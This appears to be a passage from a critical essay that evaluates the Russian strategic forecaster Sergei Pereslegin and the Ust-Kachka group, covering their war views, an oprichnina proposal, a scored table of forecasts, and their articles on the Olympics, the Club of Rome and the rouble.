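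The second main forecast is a systemic crisis of the "Anglo-Saxon" West on the scale of the fall of Rome. The 2023 volume attributes the crisis to running a complicated world by one measure, money, which lets errors build up unnoticed. Russia must then either become a separate "Civilisation of the North" or join the grey lands.

Much of this rests on a supposed project called "Inclusive capitalism", under which corporations such as BlackRock and Vanguard would govern territories directly and track everyone in them. The editors present the historian Yuval Noah Harari as one of its designers and quote him on surveillance under the skin, but he has made that point for years as a warning. The editors don't establish that the project exists, and without it the choice facing Russia is much less stark.

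### Support for the war, contempt for the elites

Zolotarev and colleagues support Russia's war aims in Ukraine. They put winning the war near the top of their list of tasks and say that Russia will have lost if it doesn't achieve the aims it announced beforehand. They describe the invasion as a war for resources, including uranium, farmland, rare earths and population.

They harshly criticise the people running the country. By their account, the elites told the young what they were fighting against but not what they were fighting for, and the oligarchs kept their profits in the West, which then took them. They cite closed surveys from 2020 in which a third of senior pupils in several regional schools wanted to leave Russia. In December 2022 they also wrote that Russia was losing the information war.

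In the group's view, then, Russia has to replace its elite to win a war but can't do so during one. Pereslegin had already examined how states removed leaders who proved inadequate in wartime in "Rotation of Elites: Military Time", an article written with others around the centenary of the 1918 armistice. The group proposes an *oprichnina*, named after the separate territory Ivan the Terrible set up in 1565, which had its own troops and administration and answered only to him.

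The 2023 volume contains five versions:

- a new capital, preferably Donetsk, or else Warsaw
- a separate government for the war zone
- separate "coloured" money for war industry
- a mass purge
- an order built on the Orthodox Church

In 2005 Pereslegin regretted not having Warsaw available. This time the editors reject moving the capital, because the move would overload the railways in wartime. They also reject the purge as too risky, and choose the separate government and the separate money. They concede that the separate government conflicts with the constitution, which would have to be suspended.

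Ivan's experience is a bad precedent. His *oprichniki* sacked Novgorod, a Russian city, in 1570. A year later they failed to stop the Crimean Tatars from burning Moscow, and Ivan abolished the institution in 1572. He later lost the Livonian War, which the editors compare with the present one.

The 2023 forecast also rules out the break-up of Russia in every scenario, including the worst, in which the population sabotages whatever the authorities try to do. Yet a Russian government would need to think through break-up more than any other bad scenario.

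### Who counted the hits?

In a 2018 summary on Pereslegin's author page, the editors of the magazine *Economic Strategies* credited Ust-Kachka's method with "a very high percentage of coincidences between forecast and the fact". They attributed the praise for the group's work to "a number of leading Russian experts" without naming them. They didn't give the percentage, the number of forecasts or a rule for what counts as a match. The magazine also has ties to Pereslegin through Alexander Ageev, who heads the institute that publishes it. Ageev later wrote with Pereslegin and spoke at the 2023 session.

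The missing numbers matter because the method produces so many statements. Even five claims in each of the twelve cells would make sixty per session, and many would come true by luck. If the group also writes three scenarios for a decision, it can later point to whichever one happened. Counting the successes fairly would require a list with dates, written before the events.

The published volumes do allow a small count of this kind:

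| Forecast | Made | So far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States returns to the Monroe Doctrine, with Brazil, Mexico, Venezuela and Canada mattering most | 2022 | A US strategy paper of late 2025 promised to enforce the doctrine, and US forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026 | Right |
| A chain of local wars near Russia's borders until 2030, including Armenia and Azerbaijan | 2023 | Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023 | Partly right |
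| The dismantling of Kazakhstan is inevitable | 2022 | Kazakhstan is intact | Wrong |
| The European Union comes apart within about ten years | 2022 | No member has left | Too early |
| A world war between the United States and China after 2030 | 2023 | – | Too early |
| The West goes the way of Rome | 2022 | No measure and no date | Too vague |

The Monroe forecast deserves credit because in December 2022 the US government was focused on Ukraine and Taiwan, and few people expected it to turn its attention to Venezuela and Canada.

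Fighting in Karabakh was much easier to forecast because Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought there in 2020 and on their border in 2022. The 2023 volume also went to press on 25 September, a few days after Azerbaijan attacked.

The forecast for Kazakhstan shows a weakness in the method itself, because readers can't judge its accuracy without knowing whether it was a prediction or a wish. At the 2022 session, the group called the country's dismantling inevitable, but by June 2023 it had dropped the idea in favour of making Central Asia a partner. The editors define a strategic forecast partly as what Russia can want from the future, so "inevitable" may have meant that they recommended it.

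The group is proudest of an older forecast. Zolotarev and colleagues say that from 2014 they expected a European war that would draw Russia in, and that in 2015–2016 they described it as a war of drones and mass armies, with artillery causing most of the losses. That describes the fighting of 2022 and 2023 well. However, this account of the forecast dates from 2023, and drones were already directing artillery in the Donbas by 2015. The original documents would show how much the group foresaw.

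The editors admit they failed to predict that the front would freeze. Their rule now is that a war becomes static if any three of four conditions hold: the fighting doesn't match pre-war expectations, both sides make the same decisions and mistakes, neither can hide its movements, and concealed, mobile artillery causes over 70 percent of losses. They devised this rule in hindsight, but it can be tested on future wars.

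Zolotarev's article of August 2026 gives the group's latest position. He expects small wars over resources, such as those in Ukraine and Iran, to lead to a global war, which he calls "War-2032/34". He presents this as the result of collective modelling and doesn't mention Pereslegin. The narrower date is an improvement on "after 2030" because the forecast can be checked by the end of 2034.

One forecast about artificial intelligence has already failed. In the 2020–2022 volume, which the editors finished less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, they called AI systems "retrospective approximators" that average old solutions and can't find new ones. They expected this to hold for the entire sixth technological order. The mathematical proofs that crossed the boundary Pereslegin drew between machine work and human research refute this forecast too. The editors have a better argument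 against letting such systems run a society, one that doesn't depend on what machines can invent. Total control, they argue, requires ever more rules, and the rules slow down every response to a new kind of problem.

### Medals, limits and the rouble

Pereslegin published two articles under his own name in *Economic Strategies* in 2021. In "Olympic Games as a Way to Evaluate the Mobilization (Strategic) Resources of the Country", he argues that a team's success depends on wealth, population and culture, combined with will, fighting spirit and patriotism. He says the same combination decides how well a state can wage war, so the medal table measures military capability. Large, rich countries tend to win more medals and have stronger armies. The Soviet Union also built its sports programme much as it built its army, by finding talent early and training it at state expense.

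Within months, the war in Ukraine tested whether Olympic medals indicate military strength. At the Tokyo games of 2021, Russia's team won 71 medals and Ukraine's won 19, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Russia had about 3.5 times as many people, so the medal ratio gave almost no information beyond population. The ratio for gold medals alone was 20 to 1, and anyone who had relied on it would have expected Kyiv to fall. Western weapons helped Ukraine, but the Russian army failed outside Kyiv before most of them arrived. India also fits the idea poorly, since it won only seven medals but has nuclear weapons and over a million soldiers.

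The second article, "The Limits That Choose Us", is about the Club of Rome, the international group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That book used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to argue that unchecked growth would end in collapse. Pereslegin holds that the Club later designed the world of 2021 by removing possibilities from it, a practice he calls "negative geoplanetary architecture". He leaves open whether this was for better or worse.

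He is surely right that the Club influenced three generations of intellectuals and politicians, and a forecast can change the future by making some plans look irresponsible. But "designed" is a much stronger claim. Between 1972 and 2021 the world's population roughly doubled and its carbon emissions more than doubled, which would be an odd result if a group that advocated limits had designed it. Pereslegin also allows that the Club may have acted independently, as the agent of financial interests, or as a Marxist "historical necessity". These explanations are so different that it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against him.

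Pereslegin's two-part article on the rouble's exchange rate (2022–2023), written with Ageev, Glazyev, D. A. Mityaev and O. A. Zolotareva, is more modest. They accept that crises have made the rate extremely hard to forecast, and examine how far existing models can still help. Many such models predict a price from its own past, which was very hard to do in 2022, when the dollar rose above 120 roubles in March and fell close to 50 by the end of June. This is the easiest part of Pereslegin's recent work to check, because a currency forecast can be compared with the actual rate every trading day.

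### Columns for *Zavtra*

Pereslegin's most regular public outlet is now probably *Zavtra*, a nationalist newspaper that also published Zolotarev's article. Its list of his columns includes "Mirages of a Multipolar World" (December 2024) and "The British Empire Project Is Closed" (January 2025), which seems to come from an interview. The second title returns to an idea in Ust-Kachka's 2020–2022 volume, whose editors thought Britain's attempt to build a bloc might have failed with the death of Elizabeth II and the disarray of the Conservative Party.

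Most of the other recent titles are about war. "Three Scenarios of Ukraine's Defeat" appeared in May 2025, and "Doomsday as a Strategy" in March 2026. In June 2026 Pereslegin published "The West's Smokescreen", on why Russia needs the complete demilitarisation of Ukraine.
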